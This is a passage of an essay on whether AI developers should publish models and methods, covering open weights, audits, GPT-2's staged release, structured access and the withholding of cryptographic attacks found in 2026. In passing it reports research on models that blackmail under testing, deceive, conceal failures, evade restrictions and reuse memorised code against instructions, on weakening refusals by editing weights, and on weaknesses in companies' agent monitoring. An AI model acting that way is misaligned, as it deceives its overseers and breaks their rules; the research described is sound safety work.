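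*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, makes the fullest argument against relying on queries. With the weights, auditors can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, instead of guessing. They can also trace what inside the model led to a bad answer, and fine-tune it to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have the company's documentation, data and internal test results, to help them decide where to look.

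All of this supports giving auditors more access, but not necessarily publication. The same paper suggests that auditors could work with the weights through a restricted interface or at a secure site, under a contract to prevent leaks.

### EleutherAI's case for releasing weights

EleutherAI argued for publishing large models. It began in July 2020 as an online chat group for people who wanted to build an open copy of GPT-3, and its current mission includes making sure that people outside a handful of companies can study such models. In early 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion weights. It also published the code and copies of the model saved every 1,000 steps during its 150,000-step training, so that researchers could study how abilities develop.

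Black and colleagues give three main reasons for the release:

1. Researchers who work on ethics and alignment (making AI pursue the goals its designers intend) need models to study, and most of them don't work at the few companies that have large ones. Black and colleagues list seven earlier works on the limits and ethics of language models that public releases had made possible.
2. Keeping models from the public does not stop governments and large companies from using them. In their view, these organisations are far more likely than a random individual to cause harm on a large scale.
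3. The release would do little to speed up the race for more capable AI, because the organisations pushing hardest already had better models.

The first reason is strong because it rests on research that already exists. The second reason is correct about who has the most power to do harm, but it compares one organisation with one individual, and a public model has a great many users. Releasing a model also does not stop a government or company from misusing its own.

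The third reason holds only if the model is well behind the best ones, as EleutherAI accepted. In the 2021 essay *Why Release a Large Language Model*, EleutherAI co-founder Connor Leahy argued that models of GPT-3's size could not be catastrophically dangerous, because GPT-3 already existed and no catastrophe had followed. EleutherAI would not have released a model with a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what it might do. The argument therefore gives little support for releasing a model that is the first to have some dangerous ability.

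The essay also claims that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because it showed that simply building a larger model worked, and any well-funded group could then do the same. The figure is a guess, but if the claim is even roughly right, publishing a method or a striking result does more damage than publishing the weights of a model that copies it. That would be a problem for people who want to publish everything.

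Later estimates suggest that the details mattered too. According to *Publication decisions for large language models*, public code for training GPT-3 would have brought GPT-NeoX-20B forward by about two months, with a 90% range of one to six months. Meta's larger OPT-175B would have come only about two weeks sooner, because Meta had more experienced engineers. These are one author's judgements, but they fit the evidence from DeepSeek-R1, where a skilled team took about two months to work out know-how missing from the paper.

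In VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI's GPT-3*, Leahy gives a more modest reason for release. He thought convincing digital content would keep getting cheaper whatever EleutherAI did, so its main influence would be on whether academics could study the technology. This seems to have been true of a small group copying an existing model, but a company deciding whether to release the world's best model has much more influence.

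### Do outsiders help safety more than capability?

Secrecy keeps outsiders from improving a system's capabilities or its safety. Bostrom observes that these two effects at first seem to cancel out. Openness helps safety on balance only if outsiders contribute relatively more to safety than to capabilities.

He gives two reasons to expect this. The first, as with filters, is that developers can easily fool themselves about safety, so they need people who don't share their assumptions. The second is that safety benefits everyone, including people who pay nothing for it, so a company has less reason to invest in it than in a better product. Independent researchers and charitable funders are more likely to choose it.

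The second reason can count against open access. If a group is unusually altruistic and careful, opening its work to everyone may bring in people who care less about safety than its own members do. Bostrom's reasons also don't account for how many outsiders work on safety and how many work on capability. Suppose 50 outside researchers use a published model for safety research and 5,000 use it to build better products. The release could speed up capability more than safety, even if each safety researcher contributes ten times as much to safety as each of the others does to capability.

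Companies sometimes misjudge their own evidence. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that covers the dangers of AI that automates AI research, and concluded that the report's conclusion was not adequately supported. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR had earlier found that people answering similar surveys judge such things poorly. This is a good example of Bostrom's first reason, but METR made the criticism with Anthropic's cooperation and without anyone publishing the model.

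### What researchers have found with open weights

Some of the best evidence for open weights comes from tests of safety methods. The researchers who found weaknesses in TAR, a safeguard against tampering, needed its original code and a model to attack.

A more recent case concerns activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer plain-language questions about what is happening inside another model. Their inventors include several people at Anthropic. In August 2026 Raffaello Fornasiere and four colleagues tested the idea on OLMo-2, a family of open models. They trained one oracle on a model with a fixation on Italian food and another on a model with a fixation on military submarines. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) reports that each oracle detected the other model's fixation but tended to miss that of the model it was trained on. Twenty more models, each with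 a secret word, showed the same pattern.

So if a company builds an oracle from a model with a hidden fault, the oracle may be unable to detect that fault. To discover this, Fornasiere and his colleagues had to train models and read their internal activity, which required access to weights but not to one of the strongest models.

The UK's AISI used another open model, GLM-5, to repeat experiments by Anthropic. The experiments used steering vectors, which push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, to make the model less aware that it was being tested. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated summary by Smith, reports that vectors made from irrelevant contrasts, such as where a book was placed, changed how often the model resorted to blackmail by as much as the vectors meant to reduce test awareness. If that holds up, a change in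 behaviour after steering is not good evidence that the model had been behaving well only because it recognised the test.

Even companies that keep their own weights private use those of other developers. Anthropic altered the weights of GLM-5.3 and found that it could weaken the model's refusals while keeping most of its normal abilities, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

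Other findings about open models did not strictly need the weights. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests in which the security company Irregular asked the model to find flaws deliberately added to open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. It repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular forbade it. Irregular could have run these tests through a service, but it used the officially released weights. Anyone can therefore repeat the tests on exactly the same model, whereas a provider can change a closed model at any time.

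For the same reason, counts of studies can exaggerate how much researchers need access to weights. By September 2026, Reuters had found at least 20 studies and evaluations that documented deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by AI agents running on Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this count shows that researchers examine such models closely, but not how many of the studies needed more than the ability to query a model.

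### Do the results apply to the strongest models?

Results from open models may not carry over to stronger closed ones. For example, researchers can't study how a model behaves late in a long cyberattack if it rarely gets that far. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 simulated cyberattacks, the best result the company had recorded for an open model. In a separate and slightly different assessment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10.

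Even models of similar size can differ in basic ways. Black and colleagues measured how much models improved when the prompt included five worked examples. GPT-NeoX-20B's average score rose by about 0.060 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the average score of a Meta model with 13 billion weights rose by only 0.018. Earlier researchers had concluded from GPT-3 alone that examples did not help on one well-known test, but the examples did help both of these open models. Black and colleagues took this as a warning against drawing strong conclusions from a single model.

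EleutherAI wanted large models because some abilities appear only above a certain size. By the same reasoning, researchers with an open model can't study the abilities that have just appeared in the best closed ones.

However, open models are now only months behind closed ones, and the two clearly share some behaviour. Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code in the same way. It had also seen them make the same progress on cyberattacks, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Research on an open model therefore often comes too late to warn the company that first built a model with the same fault. It can still help the many people who will use open models, and it can test safety methods that companies might apply to later systems.

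### Safety research that companies keep to themselves

Companies do much of the research on the strongest models but don't publish all of it. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post from 2025, collects accounts from current and former employees.

- **OpenAI.** Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote that most of its safety work isn't published and that it should do more to release it. That work deals mainly with practical risks such as hate speech and self-harm. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its research on threats to human survival does come out. Steven Adler, who has left, reported resistance to publishing work that drew attention to such threats. A former policy researcher found it much harder to publish a problem without a solution.
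- **Anthropic.** One senior researcher described a policy of publishing safety research even when it hurts the company commercially, but said that not everything comes out. Another said that researchers are generally free to publish, and that teams weigh the usefulness of a paper against the effort of writing it.

These accounts come from a handful of people, some of whom disagree. The post's author is confident that companies keep some safety research private, but much less sure why. Often the reason is probably lack of time, since a good paper takes weeks that a team could spend on the next model. Some secrecy is also sensible, because a company that finds an easy way around a public model's safeguards should not publish instructions.

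Other possible reasons are worse for everyone else. A company might want to be the only one with a reliable product, or to be ahead when regulation tightens. It might also hide a safety technique it considers too expensive, to avoid criticism for not using it. The post calls this "safety hoarding" and cites driverless cars as a precedent. In a 2025 study, people in that industry told interviewers they were reluctant to share knowledge about crashes because they saw it as a competitive advantage.

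When companies keep safety research secret, their rivals may release models with faults that somebody already knows how to fix. Outside researchers also repeat work, or avoid a subject because they wrongly assume that a company is already studying it. Unlike a general training method, a technique that only makes models safer gives little help to anyone with harmful aims, so there is rarely a good public-interest reason to keep it secret. The decision is harder when a technique makes models safer but would also help people with harmful aims.

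### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Some questions can't be answered from a model's weights alone. From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and training efficiency, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews. It withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

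METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Nobody could have learned this by downloading a model. As Mowshowitz explains, the scores of public models alone are also consistent with a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. The acceleration became clear only with the scores of internal models, which outsiders can't query.

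Anthropic could redact anything non-public in the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. According to a German translation of METR's statement in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. METR concluded that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

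Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would also provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". This worry is reasonable, because publishing an exact account of what speeds up AI research is close to publishing a general-purpose method. But the commercial and safety reasons support the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which one led to a particular redaction.

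The same difficulty had come up earlier in the year, when Anthropic attributed a jump in Mythos's ability to human researchers rather than to help from AI. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the company's admission that its most direct evidence for this claim was the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly".

Redaction is less of a problem for some subjects. Early in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, so it could assess the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A company can probably reveal that its agents cheat without helping a rival train better ones, but it can't reveal what makes its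 training efficient without giving that help.

### When the company chooses its critics

These assessments suggest that vetted access can replace publication for much safety research, and in some ways can go further. For example, open weights would not have let anyone test how well a company monitors its own agents. METR staff spent three weeks testing this at Anthropic and, with a colleague from Redwood Research, another three at OpenAI. METR's *Updates* report several new weaknesses at each company.

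The weakness of vetted access is that the company decides who gets it. Experts in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* question evaluators' independence for this reason. METR takes donations and no payment for its assessments, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has some reason to soften its criticism. METR's blunt review in May shows that such an evaluator can still be critical, but a company could choose a gentler reviewer next time.

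A large group can also be more likely to find a fault than a few experts, even if each member is much less likely to succeed. If six vetted reviewers work independently and each has a 20% chance of finding a particular serious fault, the chance that at least one finds it is about 74%. If 500 people download the model and each independently has only a 0.5% chance, the chance is about 92%. The larger group is also more likely to include someone with an unusual idea that no company would have thought to fund.

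But the public will find more faults than a few vetted reviewers only if people look for them. Most people who download a model want to use it, and large models are expensive to study. Black and colleagues acknowledged this in 2022, when running GPT-NeoX-20B took one or two high-end graphics cards and fine-tuning took much more. They concluded that wide access to models would also require wide access to computing power. Few academics could run today's largest open models on their own equipment. Vetted reviewers can use the company's computers, and the company can fix the faults they find in private before criminals learn of them.

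### Should researchers keep even alignment ideas private?

Some people who fear superintelligence think safety research is already too open. On internet forums, they argue that researchers should share even alignment ideas only with trusted colleagues. Almost any insight into how AI works also helps people build more powerful AI, and many more people and far more money go into that than into making AI safe. For example, a method for understanding a model's internals might show a company how to train the next model more efficiently.

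On this view, researchers should apply the test of differential technological development to every paper, and publish only if the paper speeds up safety more than capability. The test would still apply when an idea is already public, because drawing attention to a known idea can spread it further, much as news reports did with the horsepox synthesis. A paper that speeds up capability more than safety would fail the test even if its effect were small.

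This test is useful, but it does not justify keeping everything private. Applying it requires estimating how each kind of work affects both sides, and the effects differ a great deal. Irregular's finding that GLM-5.3 breaks rules about memorised code helps developers see what to fix, but is of very little help in building a stronger model. Fornasiere's result is mainly a reason not to trust a safety tool too much. A detailed explanation of why one training method works better than another is much more likely to advance capabilities.

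Keeping safety research private can also make AI less safe. If the inventors of activation oracles had shown them only to trusted colleagues, fewer people could have found the blind spot, and a developer might have relied on an oracle that missed a serious fault. People who trust one another often share the same assumptions, and Bostrom expects outsiders to help most in that situation. Supporters of privacy accept that it would make alignment research harder, and that no good system exists for sharing such work privately.

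Secrecy by a leading company does not achieve what they want either. When Anthropic redacts what is speeding up its research, its rivals may progress more slowly, but Anthropic still has the knowledge and can use it to build more powerful models.

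## Options between publication and secrecy

A developer that wants neither to publish a method nor to keep all its benefits to itself has several choices besides releasing only a filter. Most of them were designed for trained models. The best-known scheme comes from Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, who arranges releases in six steps from secrecy to openness:

1. **Fully closed.** Nobody outside the developer can use any part of the system, and outsiders may not know that it exists.
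2. **Gradual or staged.** The developer releases the system in parts over a set period.
3. **Hosted.** People use the model on the developer's servers through a simple interface, such as a chat window.
4. **Cloud-based.** Other people's programs send requests to the developer's servers, and the developer may also allow fine-tuning.
5. **Downloadable.** People can download the weights, but the developer keeps back other parts, such as the training data.
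6. **Fully open.** Anyone can download everything.

The more open a system is, the better outsiders can study it and the less its developer can do about misuse. Staged release fits awkwardly on this gradient because it is a schedule for moving along it, not a level of access. The gradient also has little detail on methods. Solaiman counts technical papers and training code among the components that help others copy a system, and considers them a high misuse risk, but does not give them separate levels. Explaining a method is the same as releasing it, so a developer can limit only who learns it, when, and in how much detail.

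| Option | Who decides | What the developer still controls afterwards | Does it suit a method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The developer | The stages still to come | Poorly, since the first paper gives away the idea |
| Delayed publication | The developer | Nothing once the paper is out | Yes |
| Results without the method | The developer | The method, until somebody else works it out | Yes |
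| Access through a service | The provider | Users, requests, safeguards and withdrawal | Only if the provider runs the method for its customers |
| Vetted researchers | The developer, sometimes with a government | Accounts and contracts, but not what people remember | Yes, if the researchers keep it to themselves |
| Early access for defenders | The developer, sometimes with a government | Who takes part, and when others get access | Only if defenders can use it to fix something |
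| A licence that forbids some uses | The developer, and courts if someone breaks the terms | The right to sue | Hardly |
| Disclosure to a government or small circle | The developer and whoever it tells | Little, beyond asking for secrecy | Yes |

### Staged release: the case of GPT-2

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion weights, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. Given an opening, it could often continue for several coherent paragraphs. However, it took a few tries to get a good sample, and the model sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

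In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI listed four possible misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing. It published a technical paper and the smallest version of its language model, but withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the results, but hoped that fewer would do so at first and that the field would use the time to discuss what to publish. It called the decision an experiment and wasn't sure it was right.

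The rest of the release took nine months.

| 2019 | What OpenAI released |
|---|---|
| February | The paper and a model with 124 million weights |
| May | A model with 355 million weights, and samples of text from all four versions for people building detectors |
| August | A model with 774 million weights, and a standard contract for sharing models with researchers |
| November | The full model with 1.5 billion weights, and a detector for its text |

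#### What OpenAI learned between the stages

According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI used the time to give four research organisations early access to the larger versions and to monitor online forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements.

Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text. The average ratings were 6.07 out of 10 for the version with 355 million weights, 6.72 for the next largest and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the largest version. That reasoning is fair, but comparing each version only with the previous one can hide how much the risk has grown in total.

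Another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, which showed that extremists could use the model. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the text generated by the largest version, but OpenAI considered that rate too low for anyone to rely on the detector alone.

OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse. People on the forums discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI saw no code, instructions or cases of it being done. Solaiman and colleagues attribute much of the early discussion to press coverage of the announcement, and the people involved seemed to understand little about the technology. But forums are unlikely to reveal what skilled criminals and governments are doing, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar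 models.

#### The copies

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One replication came from Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, who planned to publish it but decided not to after talking to other researchers.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the two master's students at Brown University, did publish their replication of GPT-2. Neither had worked on language models before, they and their colleagues write in *OpenGPT-2*. They adapted the public code of Grover, the model that writes fake news, and rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had recommended. OpenAI's paper gave few details of how it had cleaned its data, and the students tried to contact the company for clarification without success. Their model still performed similarly to OpenAI's on most tests. Google provided the computing power, worth about $50,000.

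The researchers who copied GPT-2 showed how easy it was to do, and they argued that releasing their model would help defenders detect machine-written text. Their copy appeared after OpenAI's August release, so it made at most the last three months of the company's delay pointless.

#### The argument over the decision

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), an essay published the day after OpenAI's announcement, makes a case for release because that side had received little careful thought, but does not claim to settle the question. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* opposes full release and rejects the comparison with Photoshop. It argues that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

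In hindsight the critics were right about GPT-2, as Altman now accepts. But the case is weak evidence about staged release in general. Nobody seems to have done much harm with any version, so we can't tell whether the stages would have prevented harm from a more dangerous model. Releasing the model in stages did let OpenAI learn from each stage before deciding on the next.

GPT-2 is better evidence of what happens when a developer publishes an idea but withholds the model. Solaiman and colleagues concede that secrecy was no longer workable, because motivated people could replicate the results from what was already public. Copying also keeps getting cheaper. gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026) puts the original training cost at $43,000 and reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained an equivalent model in January 2026 for about $73. The cost fell almost 600-fold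 in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $10 million to train today would cost $1 million in two and a half years and $100,000 in five.

Staged release works well for models because a developer can begin with a small, weak one. It is harder to apply to a method, which has no obvious small version. The method's inventors can publish the idea first, then the practical details, then the code, but the idea is often what rivals most need.

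### Delayed publication

A developer can instead delay publishing the whole paper, as Google DeepMind reportedly does for six months with some of its work. This is the simplest option for a method, but the developer loses all control over it once the paper is published.

Anthropic tried a short delay in November 2026 with four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods that should withstand attacks by quantum computers. Its researchers had used unreleased Claude models to find a quantum algorithm that in theory solves some of the underlying mathematical problems faster than any other known method, but only for keys much longer than anyone uses. Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* reports that Anthropic showed the work to several outside cryptographers on 16 November. Anthropic published the papers on 30 November, and the same day a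 new group of more than 20 cryptographers confirmed that the attack fell far short of breaking current standards.

The delay therefore gave the public an expert assessment along with the papers, but it also allowed rumours to spread for two weeks. On 26 November the journal *Nature* asked whether AI had cracked internet encryption, and by the weekend people were speculating about RSA-2048, a widely used system that the papers did not break. Even the main paper's title was hard to keep secret, as the timeline in Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* shows. On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, who had been briefed, posted a hash of it, which is a string of characters computed from the title that does not directly reveal the wording. Someone had worked out the title by 7:10 the next morning.

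The mathematician Elliot Glazer accused Anthropic and everyone else who kept the secret of causing unnecessary panic. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, mostly blames the people who speculated instead of waiting. Both are partly right. Anthropic needed some time for outside review, but an early statement that the result did not threaten any key length in use would have told attackers almost nothing and would probably have prevented most of the alarm.

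### Results without the method

Scientists normally prove that a method works by showing it to others, but a zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographers invented in the 1980s, lets them prove it without revealing the method. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours without telling him which is red. He hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls looked the same to you, you would have to guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. So 20 correct answers should convince him that the colours differ, and he still won't know which ball is red.

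Google used a proof of this kind in March 2026. The company claimed to have an algorithm that would let a quantum computer break one form of elliptic-curve cryptography, a common type of encryption, using 1,175 error-corrected quantum bits. Experts had thought an attack would need at least 20 times as many. Google kept the algorithm secret because it feared others would misuse it or develop it further.

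The algorithm stayed secret for only a few days, Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*. The proof was also faulty. A team led by the computer scientist Keegan Ryan showed that the same procedure could "prove" false claims, such as one about an attack that performs none of the necessary logical operations. Google corrected the error in April.

Rivals would have learned from even a perfect proof that such an algorithm existed and roughly how efficient it was. AI companies do something similar, without a formal proof, when they publish a model's scores but not its training method. Competitors can learn where to invest from such disclosures, as OpenAI's announcement of o1 showed. Withholding a method works best when competitors can't guess it from the result, and a developer can rarely be sure that they can't.

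### Structured access through a service

In 2022 the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane coined the term "structured access" for an arrangement in which a developer keeps its AI system and lets people use it under set conditions. The developer can then permit some uses and prevent others. Shevlane offered this as an alternative to treating release as a choice between handing over a model and hiding it.

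Solaiman thinks access through an online programming interface suits this approach well. Researchers can send a model thousands of test questions, while the developer records what they do, limits how fast they can work and bars anyone who breaks the rules. The researchers are also unlikely to end up with their own modified copy of the model.

Structured access depends on the model staying on the developer's servers. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Users of a service can also learn more than its provider intends. OpenAI had not stated the sizes of the GPT-3 models it offered, but outsiders worked them out with testing software from EleutherAI. Unlike publication, structured access also leaves the company in charge of everyone else's use, a serious drawback for people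 who worry about concentrated power.

A provider could offer structured access to a secret training method by running it for customers, who would supply the data and the scoring rule and receive a trained model. Customers would benefit from the method without learning how it worked. But a general-purpose method takes its objective from the user, so the provider would have to judge every customer's objective. It would also need to keep the resulting models on its own servers, because it could not control how customers used weights they had downloaded.

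### Vetted researchers and early access for defenders

Some forms of access suit a few trusted people better than the public. For GPT-2, OpenAI signed a non-commercial contract with each of its four partners, after negotiations it described as extensive, and gave them the model itself, a secure way of sampling its output, or both. Governments can also test models. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release, according to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*.

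Solaiman warns that restricting who may download a model is unreliable, since researchers share things with colleagues without the developer seeing. The restriction still makes the model somewhat harder to get. Developers have more control when people use the model through an account on the developers' own servers, because they can close the account. If they explain a method to a vetted researcher, they can enforce a contract against publishing it, but they can't take back the knowledge.

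#### Restricted cyber models in 2026

Developers now usually give defenders early access to models with strong cyber abilities. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, in a restricted release called Project Glasswing. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports that the founding partners included Microsoft, Google and Apple, and that the project later grew to around 200 organisations, including NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

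OpenAI chose to restrict access to some of a model's abilities rather than the whole model. In September it said it would soon release its Astra model broadly, although the model had reached the "critical" cybersecurity threshold. At first, only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A company can do this only if it keeps the weights and offers the model as a service, because anyone who has the weights has all of the model's abilities.

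An industry letter in August predicted more frequent and more complicated cyberattacks, but argued that AI was also helping defenders repair weaknesses that had built up for years. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes the letter's call to use this "defenders' window". For Mythos Preview, the window lasted about five months, until the release of GLM-5.3 made similar abilities public.

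Larger groups of defenders can fix more software but are harder to police. If each organisation independently has a 0.5% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is 2.5% for five organisations and 63% for 200. Miller (2026) reports in *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* that a small group of unauthorised users gained access to Mythos in April despite the restrictions. A provider can cut off intruders once it notices them, but they will still know about any software flaws they have already found.

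The choice of partners also affects how many people early access protects. A company that makes widely used software can fix it for millions of customers, including small organisations that would never qualify for early access themselves. Organisations that rely on software they wrote years ago gain much less if they aren't given early access.

This option rarely suits a general training method. Defenders could use Mythos Preview to find and repair specific flaws, but learning a better way to train models would not in itself help them do this.

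### Licences that forbid certain uses

A developer can also publish a model under a licence that forbids some uses. Meta let researchers and businesses use its Llama 2 models if they accepted a policy against uses that break the law or other applicable rules (*Llama 2*, 2023). It also supplied sample code for basic safety checks.

License terms influence people who have something to lose. A company with lawyers will probably obey them, and a website may remove a copy shared in violation of them. Someone already planning fraud will not be deterred by the prospect of breaching a contract. Even if Meta learned of the breach, suing an anonymous user in another country would seldom be practical.

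Licences are weaker still for methods. Copyright covers a paper's text and code but not its ideas, so a reader can write new code and ignore the licence. A patent can cover some methods, but to get one the inventor must publish enough detail for others to reproduce the invention. A patent helps a company collect royalties but does little to stop a criminal from using the method.

### Conjecture's rules for sharing ideas

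Most of these options apply once a developer has something to release, but an idea can spread much earlier, in a conversation or an internal chat channel. Leahy, who had decided not to publish a copy of GPT-2, later co-founded Conjecture, an AI alignment company in London. In 2022 the company published an internal policy on information that might speed up the development of dangerous AI.

The policy has three levels. Secret information is limited to named individuals, private information may circulate within a defined group, such as the company's staff, and public information is open to anyone. Suppose a researcher studying a model's internals notices something that could make training much cheaper. If the company classifies the finding as secret, the researcher may discuss it with the two colleagues cleared to know it, but not with the rest of the team. The company can reclassify the finding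 if it later learns that rivals have been using it for a year.

The main advantage is that people agree on the rules before they have an exciting result and a reason to bend them. The rules also suit methods, since they control who learns an idea rather than who can run a program. But secrecy inside a company, like secrecy between companies, causes people to miss mistakes and repeat each other's work. The company must also rely on people to stay silent after they leave.

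### The cryptography findings of 2026

The cryptographic attacks that AI models found in 2026 led companies to withhold methods for safety reasons, which is rare. Anthropic handled three sets of findings differently.

| Finding | What it threatened | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| July: attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the AES cipher | No system in use | Described both attacks publicly |
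| November: the quantum algorithm for lattice problems | Current standards in theory, but not at key lengths in use | Showed drafts to experts and the US government, then published |
| December: weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found separately | Some of the cryptography that protects the internet | Told the US government, announced that the weaknesses exist, and withheld the methods |

The July attack reduced the estimated effort of breaking the smallest version of HAWK by a factor of about 67 million, and HAWK's designers withdrew it from a US standards competition the next day. Anthropic could explain the attack in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) without endangering anybody, because no production system depended on HAWK. The more a finding threatened systems that people rely on, the fewer people Anthropic told how it worked, which seems a sensible rule for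 attacks.

#### The joint statement

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement about the most serious findings. It describes weaknesses in the mathematics behind some current cryptography, which do not affect the newer post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and added safeguards to stop their models helping people develop new attacks. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They also planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, years earlier than previously planned.

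The public cannot check these claims, but some outsiders have done so. In *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, Constantin (2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the US National Security Agency had briefed. Whitehouse called the discovery new and valid and agreed that it posed no immediate threat.

Withholding an attack on encryption is much easier to justify than withholding a general-purpose training method. The attack has an obvious harmful use, and people can protect themselves by switching to another encryption system without knowing how the attack works. Once enough of them have switched, the attack could be published. A better training method has many good uses, and people can't make it safe to publish by upgrading their systems.

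#### Careful disclosure or slower research?

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the US government asked the companies to go further and pause this line of research, partly because officials feared that China might steal the results. It is unclear whether all of them paused. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026) points out that the joint statement suggests OpenAI and Anthropic are continuing.

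The statement cites Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, Goldwasser (2026) distinguishes being cautious about publishing discoveries from slowing discovery. She supports private disclosure where people need time to assess a threat and fix their systems. But she argues that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories, so pausing research would leave defenders ignorant of weaknesses that an adversary may find anyway. Cryptography has also become stronger through decades of open attempts to break it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the subject, though not obviously in this conclusion.

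Two companies found these weaknesses separately within months, which supports her on one point, that others can probably find them too. The officials' fear of theft is a better objection, because nobody can steal a discovery that hasn't been made. Continuing the research while restricting the results makes sense only if the companies can keep the results secure, and VandeHei notes that they police their own security.

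#### How much should the public know?

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks the companies disclosed too little. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Calls for Better Disclosure of Cryptographic Advances*, he believes researchers should name the affected algorithms and explain how serious the problem is even when the result itself is too dangerous to publish. He complained that the hints had turned cryptography into a social game in which people compete for leaks.

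Naming the algorithms would show attackers where to look, but it would also help organisations decide what to replace first. The names may not stay secret, because defenders act in public. On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used form of elliptic-curve cryptography. Anyone looking for weak algorithms could take that as a clue.

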